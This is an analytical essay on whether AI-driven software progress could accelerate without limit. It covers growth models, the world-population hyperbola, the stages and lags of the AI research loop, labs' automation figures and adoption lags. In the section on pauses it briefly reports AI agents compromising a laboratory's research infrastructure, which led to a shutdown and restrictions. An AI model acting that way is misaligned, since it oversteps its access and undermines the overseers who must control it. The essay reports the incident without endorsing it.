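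David Roodman, in an analysis of long-run growth for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives an example of a whole economy whose growth speeds up. Its four inputs (labour, capital, skills and technology) and its output all start at 1. In each generation, investment raises each input by the amount of the economy's current output. In the first generation this doubles all four inputs. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. In the second generation each input rises from 2 to 6, and output reaches 36. In the third, output reaches 1,764.

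The growth rate rises with each generation, even though the generations do not get shorter. Roodman remarks that working through them one at a time produces very large numbers but never infinite ones.

### Floors and ceilings

A ceiling limits A itself, whereas a floor limits only how fast A grows. Ord lists several possible causes. Even the best possible neural network might use the same computers much less effectively than some other kind of AI would. Training data might lack the information needed for certain skills. Progress might also stall much earlier because of some limitation in the AI system that began the process.

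The level of A at which the loops reach the floor determines which limit takes effect first. In the doubling example, a loop takes 24/A months, so it reaches a one-month floor when A is 24. If the ceiling were a million times the starting level, A would still have about 15 doublings to go, which would take 15 months at one month each. The loops would never reach the floor if the ceiling were only ten times the starting level.

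The order can change if loop times respond less strongly to better software. Suppose loop length is proportional to A^(−0.1), so that each doubling of A shortens the loop by about 7%. To cut the loop from 24 months to one, A would have to rise to about 63 trillion times its starting level. In Forethought's simulations, the ceiling is between a million and 10 quadrillion times the starting level, so either limit could come first.

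A ceiling can also slow growth long before A gets near it. The usual equation for growth that levels off is the logistic equation,

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K),

where k is the growth rate far below the ceiling and K is the ceiling. When A is 1% of K, it still grows at 99% of the full rate, so the ceiling gives little warning. In Forethought's simulations, where the returns to research decline with every doubling, acceleration can end much earlier. If r starts at 1.2, A has by then reached only about 10 to 460 times its starting level, depending on the ceiling. The level of 24 at which the doubling example reaches a one-month floor lies inside this range.

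Both limits stop the growth rate from rising, so at first we might not be able to tell them apart from a graph of A alone. Records of individual loops would be more informative. If loops stop getting shorter but each still multiplies A by as much as before, the process has reached a floor. If each loop multiplies A by less than the last, even though researchers have as much time and computing power as before, a ceiling is the more likely cause.

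### World population as a test

World population once appeared to be heading for infinity and then stopped accelerating, so it offers a historical case in which to look for these limits. Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the formula

N = 179 billion / T^0.99,

where N is the number of people and T is the number of years left until the predicted divergence in November 2026. The typical error was about 7%, and the date had an uncertainty of five and a half years either way. They also calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

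With T years left, population on this curve grows at a rate of 0.99/T per year and doubles in about T/2 years. In 1960, with 67 years left, it was growing at about 1.5% a year and would next double in a little over 33 years.

Kremer showed that the feedback between population and technology can produce such a curve. Suppose that the number of people the world can support is proportional to its level of technology, and that population always rises to this number. If every person is equally likely to have a useful idea, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. The growth rate of population is then proportional to population too, so

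dN/dt = cN²,

where c is a constant, and N follows a hyperbola. In this simple form, the model has no lag. More food immediately means more inventors, with no wait for children to grow up.

Actual population began to fall behind the formula only around 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes an essay in which the economist Javier Birchenall notes that the formula beat conventional projections, which repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s.

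Yet population growth had already peaked in 1968, at 2.1% a year, and by 2020 it had fallen by half, according to Roodman. The formula stayed accurate for another 25 years after the peak because population had risen above the level it predicted. The formula's growth rate for 1968 is only 1.7%, lower than the actual rate. Its rate reached 2.1% by 1980 and kept rising while actual growth slowed. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) relays a slightly different peak, 2.3% in 1963, which the formula's rate would not match until about 1984. For 2020 the formula gives more than 25 billion people, about three times the real number.

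### Kapitza's time constant

The physicist Kapitza (1996), in *The phenomenological theory of world population growth*, proposed a formula without the infinity. With the values in *Will the Population of Humanity in the Future be Stabilized?*, it is

dN/dt = 186 billion / ((2007 − t)² + H²),

where t is the calendar year and H is a time constant of 42 years, roughly a human lifetime. Without H, population would follow a hyperbola and diverge in 2007. Centuries before that date, H makes almost no difference. In 1965, 42 years before it, H halves the speed of growth, and in 2007 it limits growth to about 105 million people a year. Population then levels off at about 14 billion.

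*Models of the World human population growth* (2009) points out that Kapitza's formula also produces a peak in the percentage growth rate. With the values above, the peak is 1.7% in 1989, two decades after the real one.

*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) raises a different objection. On a hyperbola with an exponent of 1, 1/N plotted against time is a straight line that reaches zero at the date of divergence. A line fitted to the data reaches zero in 2030, which the paper considers incompatible with Kapitza's date of 2007. But the tangent at 1965 to the graph of 1/N for Kapitza's own formula reaches zero in 2031, so a late date need not count against him if the fitted line relies heavily on the mid-twentieth century.

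Kapitza's time constant is not the kind of lag that rules out divergence in the software model. The speed of growth in his formula depends on the calendar date, whereas with a true lag it would depend on the population a lifetime earlier. If Kremer's equation had a 42-year lag, population would never become infinite, but it would keep accelerating rather than level off at 14 billion. *Will the Population of Humanity in the Future be Stabilized?* adds that Kapitza's theory assumes growth follows the same pattern at every scale and leaves out the influences that might control population. So even a good fit would not show that the length of a human life had caused the slowdown.

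### Did a lag stop the acceleration?

Human generations do impose a minimum lag, because a newborn child cannot have children or invent anything for many years. Together with the largest possible family, this lag sets a maximum growth rate. If a generation takes 27 years and each woman has six children who survive to adulthood, the population triples every generation, growing about 4% a year. Von Foerster's hyperbola would not have reached this rate until about 2002.

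Growth peaked at about half that rate, several decades earlier. At 2.1% a year, population multiplies by less than 1.8 in 27 years, or about 3.5 surviving children per woman. People could have had larger families, so the biological limit does not explain why growth slowed in the late 1960s.

This happened because people began to have fewer children. Through most of history, Roodman writes, better ways to grow wheat or raise sheep led in the end to more people and did little for living standards. Over the last century or so, families in most of the world have become smaller and living standards have risen. Technology has kept improving, but its benefits no longer go mainly into a larger population. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, suggest that better education may have contributed to the change, which they date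 to around 1970.

Von Foerster and colleagues had called for something similar. They wanted society to hold population constant, and calculated that this would require roughly halving the birth rate. Today's global birth rate is slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to SciTechDaily, but population is still growing because people live longer.

Human population growth slowed because each generation began to add less, and the time between generations had little to do with it. If families had stayed large, the generation time would eventually have kept the population from becoming infinite, but growth of 4% a year would have continued until something else stopped it. Population therefore gives little evidence about how a feedback loop behaves when it reaches a minimum lag, because falling fertility ended the acceleration first.

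### Was long-run growth hyperbolic at all?

The test also assumes that population followed a hyperbola before the twentieth century. The researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that the record shows this, for either population or economic output. Estimates for early periods are very rough, and growth could be faster now than in the distant past without having accelerated smoothly in between. He points to archaeological evidence that farming brought separate surges of growth in different regions. History might be better described as a few eras, each with its own pattern of growth. Among the alternatives to a hyperbola, he thinks it most likely that growth within each era was irregular but stayed below a rough maximum rate, which rose from one era to the next.

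Birchenall's essay includes an example of how such breaks could mislead a forecaster. According to Nautilus, he calculates that someone in 200 BCE who extrapolated from population growth in the Neolithic, when farming began, would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

Zaccone and Trachenko also divide the past 12,000 years into several patterns, including steady exponentials and plateaus. For the decades from 1929 to 1978, they compare two curves. One is exp((t/τ)^1.52), with τ here a constant of about 59 years, which is super-exponential but never becomes infinite. The other comes from the equation

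dN/dt = (N/τ) exp(KN),

with a positive K, and it diverges. Both agree fairly well over those decades, yet if the old trend had continued, the second would have reached infinity as early as 2053. To describe the slowdown after 1970, Zaccone and Trachenko make K negative. A model that can change K from period to period will fit almost any history, so its success says little about what drove the changes.

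Roodman reached a conclusion closer to Kremer's. He studied gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His model lets the growth rate rise with the size of the economy and adds random shocks, so that a plague or war can affect later growth. After fitting the model, he simulated 10,000 alternative histories, and actual output mostly stayed between their 40th and 60th percentiles. In simulations starting from 2019, output almost always became infinite at a finite date, with a median of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either way.

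Part of the disagreement is about what counts as hyperbolic growth. Garfinkel mainly tested whether the growth rate was proportional to output. Roodman replied that output diverges in finite time if its growth rate is proportional to any positive power of output, and he estimated that power at about 0.55. He also accepted that growth might have accelerated in separate episodes, but did not think this made another explosion less likely. The economist Robin Hanson had described history as a series of exponential eras and concluded from their pattern that output in the next one might double within days or weeks.

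Roodman's own tests support some of Garfinkel's doubts. He repeatedly fitted the model to the data before a given date and compared its forecast with what happened next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, so the nineteenth century seems to have departed from the earlier pattern. Since 1990, four results in a row have shown slower growth than the model predicted. Roodman says it is hard to know whether this slowdown is permanent or a pause that might last a century.

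## Which lags lie on the software-only loop, and how long are they?

Human population growth slowed before the length of a generation became the limit. Software-only growth could reach such a limit if its generation time cannot fall below some minimum. An idea for a better training method must go through small experiments, a full training run, post-training, tests, and internal release, while a change to the tools around an existing model can skip most of these stages. Laboratories publish few of the durations, so several of the best figures are outside estimates or are inferred from costs.

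### From an idea to a small experiment

People still choose most research directions. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's staff set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Its coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own, devote only a tiny share of their output to high-level planning. OpenAI gives no figure for how long it takes to settle on an idea.

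AI systems might shorten this stage. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on standard tests, and sometimes outperformed human experts. In a related test, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), staff found 129 moments when a researcher working with an AI system had taken a detour, and asked several models what they would have done next. Another model, which was shown how each session ended, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Anthropic's best model five months earlier. Because the staff had picked moments when the human chose badly, the test does not show that the model has better judgement in general.

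Small experiments take hours or days, and AI has already shortened some of them. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the cause in about two hours, which would normally have taken people two or three days. Researchers also spend less time waiting for colleagues. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for people whose experiments had failed, but attendance has dropped, and one team has ended its office hours.

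In a larger trial, Anthropic asked AI agents to find out how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using $18,000 of computing and a total of 800 hours of work by agents running in parallel. But their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic deploys. A laboratory can finish a small experiment in days and still have to wait for a much larger one to learn whether the improvement is real.

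### Waiting for a training run

A successful idea often has to wait for the next training run to start. OpenAI describes much of AI research as an effort to get improvements into one of its core training runs. Chan and colleagues note that pretraining, the main run, requires reserved computers and months of planning. If a laboratory started a core run every six months, an idea that arrived at a random time would wait three months on average. Shorter and cheaper runs would reduce this wait because the laboratory could start them more often.

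The run itself takes about three months, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Chan, Winter and colleagues more recently estimated three months or more. The length is partly the laboratory's choice. If training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can train an equally capable model in half the time or a better one in the same three months. Laboratories have mostly used such gains to build better models.

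Training runs could not be shortened indefinitely. Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, each starting from the weights the previous step produced. Extra computers can process more data within a step, but they cannot start the next step early. If a run needs a million steps and each takes at least one second, the run would take at least eleven and a half days, even with unlimited computers. Better software could reduce the number of steps or the time each takes, but it could not reduce either to zero.

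### Would retraining block an explosion?

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's analysis, asked whether the need to train each new model from scratch would prevent software progress from accelerating. His theoretical argument underlies the training variant in Forethought's simulations, where doubling the pace of progress takes six doublings of software instead of five, or about 20% longer. The delay is proportionally larger in extreme scenarios. If one doubling of software would have doubled the pace without retraining, two are needed with it.

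Davidson also built a simple numerical model. It starts when a laboratory has just spent 100 days training the first AI system that can do all AI research, and the computers from that run are free. In the version without retraining, the laboratory uses all of them to develop better algorithms, and each discovery takes effect at once. In the version with retraining, it uses half of them to develop algorithms and the other half to continue training the system with the newest algorithms. The productivity of the AI workforce rises in proportion to the total training the system has received, adjusted for better algorithms.

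In the second version, little changes at first because the new training is small compared with the initial 100 days. After 60 days the adjusted total is 1.6 times its starting value, and after 100 days it is 2.5 times. Better algorithms then make each further day of training add more to the total, which grows faster and faster until it diverges.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months to divergence without retraining | With retraining, first run of 30 days | With retraining, first run of 100 days |
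|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | – | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining roughly triples the time to divergence if the first run lasts 100 days and doubles it if the run lasts 30 days. Both effects are much larger than the 20% in the theoretical argument. The numerical model assumes a sudden start, in which software improves about ten times as fast as it does today while training still takes over three months. If automation came gradually, laboratories could shorten their training runs along the way. Forethought calls the analysis a rough research note and has limited confidence in its conclusions.

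Neither calculation includes a minimum lag. In the numerical model, an algorithm that researchers find in the morning improves training that afternoon and makes the system slightly more productive straight away, though most of the benefit arrives later. This immediate benefit is also what allows divergence in Appleby and Patterson's equation. A laboratory that trains a new model from scratch gets no benefit until that model is good enough to use.

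In the theoretical argument, a 90-day run would take about two hours after ten halvings and seven seconds after twenty. Davidson's results therefore support the claim that retraining does not have to stop an acceleration. They do not show that growth could diverge if training had a minimum length. He expects real capabilities to reach some other limit first, and he warns that retraining would cause a longer delay if laboratories could not divide the work among enough computers.

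### Improving a model without retraining it

A laboratory can avoid some of this delay by improving a model it has already trained. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, conclude that it may be possible to avoid both long training runs and expensive experiments. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed such techniques from the first years of large language models, including teaching a model to use a web browser, asking it to reason step by step, and having a second model choose the best of many answers.

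To compare such different techniques, they calculated how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Most techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one. The extra training usually took less than 1% of the computing power used in the original run. The table gives some of their estimates and converts the extra training into time, assuming the laboratory uses the same computers as for a 90-day run.

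| Technique | Equivalent increase in training computation | Extra training, as a share of the original | Time on the same computers | Computing cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20-fold | about 0.1% | 2 hours | unchanged |
| Using a web browser | over 13-fold | about 0.01% | 13 minutes | unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | over 9-fold | none | none | 10 times |
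| Choosing the best of 100 answers | over 26-fold | about 0.05% | 1 hour | 200 times |
| Training on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5-fold in science, over 67-fold in mathematics | about 10% | 9 days | unchanged |

The last column matters when the stock of computers is fixed. If each answer takes 200 times as much computation, the same computers can produce only 1/200 as many answers. This may be worthwhile for a hard problem, but the software level A rises only if the answers improve enough to outweigh the drop in their number.

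The times leave out the human work of developing each technique, which Davidson and colleagues did not estimate. They also relied on other researchers' experiments and had little confidence in any single figure. Many gains applied only to one kind of task, and it was unclear how large a gain the techniques could produce together. Several worked only in models above a certain size. This supports Ord's argument that fast loops run out of gains unless slower ones keep improving the underlying model.

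Post-training has kept improving AI, as expected. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* attributes much recent progress to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. But the low costs of 2023 may not apply to this method, which can require many more attempts than older forms of fine-tuning. OpenAI tracks the computing power used for such training but does not say how long a run takes. A lag of hours or days is therefore a reasonable estimate for the older techniques, but not for all post-training today.

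In reinforcement learning, a model must finish an attempt before a program can score it, and later practice builds on what the model learned from earlier attempts. If the problems are large software projects that take a model a day, each round of practice on whole projects takes at least a day, even if the laboratory runs thousands of attempts at once.

### Tests and human review

Before researchers rely on a new model, they test whether it works well and behaves safely. Some of these tests can overlap with training. OpenAI now requires evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, but these checks add to the lag only when they delay the next step. Other tests have to wait for the finished model.

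A laboratory can run thousands of test tasks at the same time, so the longest task sets the minimum testing time. That minimum could rise as models improve. Anthropic reports that the length of tasks AI systems can reliably complete, measured by how long they take people, has been doubling about every four months. Testing whether a model can carry out a month-long project takes longer than testing whether it can fix a bug, unless the model's speed increases in the same proportion as task length.

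Human review is harder to speed up. Anthropic expects it to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has already happened inside the company. Such a bottleneck is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process can save at most the time that part used to take. If a loop consists of nine days of experiments and then one day of review, instant experiments would make it ten times as fast, but the day of review would remain as a minimum lag.

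Laboratories could remove that minimum by letting AI systems do the review. Anthropic already has Claude examine every proposed change to its code for defects. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. A laboratory that relied on this review alone would have missed most of those bugs, although a later model might do better. How long human review takes depends on how much checking people think they need and how much delay they will accept.

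Quick review can also move a delay to a later stage. Chan and colleagues point out that defects in a scientific result may not be discovered until long after publication. If an AI researcher builds ten experiments on a faulty result, the laboratory may have to repeat all ten. A short measured loop is therefore useful only if most of the improvements that pass through it are real.

### Internal and public release

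The software loop closes when a laboratory starts using a new model internally, which may be long before the public gets access. Anthropic's charts show separate dates for internal access to Mythos Preview and for its release, and by March 2026 the company was already asking research staff how much the model helped them. At OpenAI, spending on coding agents rose steeply in late July. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guesses that employees gained access then to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, they had it for up to about six weeks before its release in early September.

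Public releases are therefore a poor guide to generation times. Forethought put the gap between the releases of leading models at one to two years in early 2025. During that time, a laboratory may have used several unreleased versions in its research. It may also have finished a model and held it back for commercial reasons or to build safeguards against misuse by customers. Such delays do not lengthen the software loop if the laboratory can use the model in the meantime.

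People also take time to adopt tools they already have access to. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median had risen to more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Better models and more computers probably account for part of the increase, but people also needed months to change how they worked. AI systems doing the research would avoid this delay, because a laboratory can switch every agent to a new model at once after approving it.

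### Which stages could keep shrinking?

| Stage | Current duration | Main causes | How far better software could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an idea | no published figure | human judgement | to very little, if AI systems choose |
| Small experiment | hours to days | computing power, human guidance | to the shortest run that gives a reliable answer |
| Waiting for a core run | possibly months | planning, reserved computers | to very little, if runs become short and frequent |
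| Pretraining | about three months | computing power, steps in sequence | to the minimum time for those steps |
| Post-training | minutes to days for older methods; no published figure for large reinforcement-learning runs | computing power, length of each attempt | to the time for a sequence of attempts |
| Tests | no published figure | longest test task, policy | to the length of that task |
| Human review | no published figure | reading speed, staff numbers, policy | little, unless people do less of it |
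| Internal release and use | immediate for AI agents, up to months for people | approval, working habits | to very little |

Every route through these stages contains at least one sequence of computations, so each has a minimum lag. That minimum might be seconds for a change to the tools around a model, and hours or days for a new model. Software could still improve enormously before the lag reached that minimum.

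People can impose much longer floors on the lag. A laboratory that requires a week of human review for every new model can produce at most 52 generations of models a year, however good its software becomes. But it can drop this rule at any time, and a rival may never adopt it. The floors certain to exist are probably short, and those long enough to matter in practice depend on decisions by laboratories and governments.

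### What the laboratories' figures measure

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how much AI contributes to their research. Most of these figures measure how much work AI systems do, and none measures how long the loop takes.

| Company | Figure from 2026 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged in May | share of one kind of work |
| Anthropic | the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024 | volume of output |
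| Anthropic | research staff estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce 4 times as much | self-reported productivity |
| Anthropic | Claude made a small training program run about 52 times as fast | skill at one task |
| OpenAI | agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human labour | quantity of AI labour |
| OpenAI | over half of successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours needed human intervention | independence of the agents |

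The 52-fold speed-up comes closest to measuring a stage of the loop, because faster training code can shorten a training run. A year earlier, Claude's average speed-up on the same test was about 3-fold, and a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. But the test program trains a small model, and engineers have presumably already removed most of the waste from the code for their largest runs. A 52-fold speed-up would cut a 90-day run to less than two days, and nothing in Anthropic's post suggests that this is possible.

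Anthropic warns that its count of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity and that staff probably overestimated how much the model helped them. Its estimate for research as a whole is much lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of R&D Acceleration* (2026) reports that Anthropic described its research in its August risk report as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast. This is compatible with a large increase in code, because even if writing code had taken half of all research time and now took none, research would be only twice as fast.

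Research could move twice as fast without the loop getting shorter. Suppose a laboratory trains a new model every three months, and AI helps its staff find twice as many improvements for each one. The rate of progress would double, but the generation time would still be three months. The rate would also double if the laboratory found the same number of improvements per model but shortened the generation time to six weeks. All the figures in the table could be the same in both cases.

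OpenAI also reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since its records began in January 2025. It cautions that its computing power has grown considerably over that period. The increase could therefore come from more computers, faster experiments or more experiments at the same time, and only faster experiments shorten the loop. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

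Chan and colleagues describe how a last bottleneck could make such statistics misleading. AI might do almost all the work in a laboratory, while the time people take to choose the research direction still limits progress. Automating that last task could greatly speed up research but would hardly change the share of work that is automated.

### Pauses as added lags

Safety pauses in 2026 lengthened parts of the loop. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used to run training environments. It restored the service with tighter restrictions and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Anthropic paused some of its training environments for several weeks that summer.

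A two-week pause lengthens a six-month generation by about 8% and a one-month generation by almost half. A single pause does not change whether growth diverges in finite time, because adding two weeks to a finite total time leaves it finite. A two-week pause in every generation would rule out such divergence, because it would set a minimum lag.

OpenAI's data show how a laboratory can work around a restriction on only some of its models. On 7 August, OpenAI confined GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the number of processors assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter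 of the reinforcement learning processors, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should include what happens to computing power when new controls take effect. The restriction delayed improvements to Astra, but work on other models continued and may have produced discoveries that a later Astra could use. A pause therefore sets a minimum lag for the whole laboratory only if it covers every model that can contribute to further research. OpenAI's two-week pause did not set such a minimum, because some research continued throughout.

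### Proposals to report loop times

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures of automation and its effects, but none measures how long one pass around the loop takes. The closest is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, which tracks the speed of progress but not the number of generations that produced it. Two other measures, how researchers divide their time and how a company divides its computing power, could together show where people or machines spend most of their effort, but not how long an improvement sits in a queue while nobody works on it.

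Two proposals from Chan and colleagues would help to find human floors. Companies would list which actions AI systems may take without approval, such as starting a training run or changing the code of a live product. They would also record when people discovered each defect in AI-generated work. Chan and colleagues warn that formal permissions may differ from practice, because staff may approve requests with little checking. A required approval might then take minutes on average, even though the rules appear to impose a long delay.

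*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises a different problem with these measures: there is no clear level at which automation becomes excessive. Anthropic already publishes some such figures but has not proposed thresholds at which they would trigger limits. Reported loop times would have the same problem unless laboratories or regulators decided in advance how short a loop they would accept.

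Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Burtsev also lists the length of the development cycle among the quantities researchers need to measure. In his model, the relevant delay runs from an improvement in capability to the resulting increase in research productivity, so measuring only the training run would underestimate it.

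A useful report would give three dates for each major improvement: when researchers found it, when the laboratory began to train a model with it, and when the laboratory first used that model to do research. It would also estimate how much each improvement contributed to the total gain. Otherwise, a laboratory that updated its tools every hour and its underlying model twice a year could report an average lag of a few hours, even if most of its progress came from the model updates.

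## Would more general AI need less rearrangement of work?

A laboratory can move all its AI agents to a new model on the day it approves one. Factories, hospitals and law firms have usually had to change how people work before they benefited from a new technology, and this has often taken decades. Some forecasters expect general AI to need much less rearrangement, because it could do a job the same way the person doing it now does. Adoption lags would then shrink as AI improved. Others think much of the lag has little to do with how capable the AI is.

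### Why electricity took decades to pay off

In the late 1980s, economists could not explain why computers were spreading so fast while measured productivity grew so slowly. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David looked to the electric dynamo for a precedent. New York and London had generating stations by the early 1880s. Yet an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to an account of David's work on the website History News Network.

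A steam-powered factory ran on one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts, all at the same speed. Builders therefore stacked the floors around the engine. When electricity arrived, owners at first replaced only the engine and kept the shafts and belts (Faster, Please!, *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*). The large gains came later, when factories gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the whole shift to between 1880 and 1930. The shift reduced the energy needed to drive machinery, but Devine thinks the greater output per unit of labour and capital mattered more.

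David argued that owners were slow to rebuild because it did not pay to scrap a serviceable factory designed for steam or water power. Owners also had to learn how to run an electric one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that workers in the new factories had more autonomy, so firms had to hire and train them differently, and only experiments across many industries could show what worked. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station opened, the productivity statistics showed little benefit.

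Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson built a model of this pattern, which they call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing and redesign the firm's work around a new technology, so output falls to 90. Official statistics show a 10% fall in productivity because they do not count the new way of working as output. After the redesign, all 100 workers produce 130 units a year. On a graph, productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, tracing a J. A technology that firms could use without any redesign would cause no dip, and its benefits would arrive two years earlier.

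### The drop-in worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described such a technology in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). His "drop-in remote worker" is an AI system that joins a company much as a new remote employee would. It uses the same programs and documents, messages colleagues and works on its own for weeks. Somebody has to connect a weaker system to the company's records and divide the work into pieces it can handle. Aschenbrenner expected this to take so long that drop-in workers might arrive before companies had finished integrating the weaker systems, in which case the economic effect could be quite sudden.

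The argument consists of three separate claims about the lag. If the system can use the tools people already use, the company has no new software to build. If it can learn the company's procedures from documents and colleagues, nobody has to write them out for it. Where the work does need a redesign, the system can do much of that itself, so the ten workers in the example could stay at their jobs.

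Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) builds part of this lag into its definition of what AI can do. Under this definition, AI can "readily" perform a task only if the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable and organisations that prioritised them could finish within a year. A system that could do a job only after years of restructuring does not meet the definition. AI can therefore become more capable, by this definition, either by performing better or by needing less preparation.

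Davidson also distinguishes how fast AI capabilities improve from how fast AI changes the world. If more advanced systems have shorter adoption lags, the world can change faster than capabilities improve. Suppose one system becomes available in 2028 and firms need eight years to use it productively, while a better one becomes available in 2032 and needs only five. Their effects arrive in 2036 and 2037, so the economy absorbs four years of technical progress in one year. If the better system needed only three years, its effects would arrive in 2035 and firms would have little reason to finish adopting the older one. Davidson also considers the opposite case, in which regulation and safety concerns hold back capable systems and ease only over decades. His own economic forecasts leave out various possible delays of this kind.

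The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, thinks generality has already shortened the lag. Its essay *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* contrasts two ways AI has entered medicine. A hospital that wanted one of the specialised prediction tools of the 2010s had to hold meetings, sign a contract, hire technicians and train its doctors. Today many doctors type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether they have missed anything, often without involving the hospital. The essay compares this to a lawyer consulting a paralegal.

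Electrification suggests a limit to this argument, because the first electric motors were also drop-in replacements. Owners could replace a steam engine with a motor without rearranging the factory, but they gained little until they rearranged it. An AI worker might bring much larger gains, but the old workflow would still limit them. Suppose a junior lawyer takes nine hours to draft a contract and a partner takes three hours to review it. By Amdahl's law, even a system that drafts instantly would make the whole process only four times as fast. To go further, the firm must change who reviews contracts and how. The largest gains therefore depend on the third claim about drop-in workers, that they can reorganise work themselves, which is also the claim that depends most on other people's consent.

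### Why capability might not be enough

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transformative effects of AI to take decades, even if progress in AI methods becomes arbitrarily fast. They separate the invention of a method, such as a new kind of model, from the development of products that use it, people's or firms' decisions to adopt those products, and wider changes in organisations, laws and norms. In their view, each stage has its own speed limits, and a better model does not remove those on the later stages.

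The Knight First Amendment Institute essay accepts that generality reduces some of the work. It describes progress in computing as a "ladder of generality", where each rung reduces the effort programmers need to make a computer do a new task. Large language models, for example, have made it fairly easy to build a translation program. But the essay argues that this has not happened where mistakes have serious consequences and the task is hard to simulate. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because developers needed data from real roads to improve each version and could safely expand its use only a little at a time.

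Safety is a reason to delay using even systems that seem ready. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it relied partly on doctors having already made the diagnosis it was meant to make. A more capable system might avoid that mistake, but a hospital would still have good reason to ask for evidence from real wards, since Epic's tool had also done well in the company's tests.

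The AI Futures Project replies that such examples show only how the most cautious organisations behave, whereas the boldest determine how fast a technology spreads. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the dispute, lists possible early movers, including start-ups, countries with little regulation and companies that disregard rules, as Uber disregarded taxi laws. These could then outcompete everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on self-driving cars suggests otherwise. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had a lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety contributed to Waymo's success. But these are only a few companies in one industry, where failures are visible and can kill. A company that used unreliable AI for its bookkeeping might keep its advantage for much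 longer.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered the point about doctors in their AI as Normal Technology newsletter. Surveys that find widespread use of AI among doctors include mundane tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Asking for a second opinion is more serious, but the doctor still makes the decision, and malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from handing it over. Both sides can be right about their own examples. Informal help spreads quickly because it changes nobody's responsibilities, but a drop-in worker would take over the doctor's. The popularity of chatbots with doctors is therefore better evidence of how easily AI fits into existing work than of how soon hospitals would let it replace a doctor.

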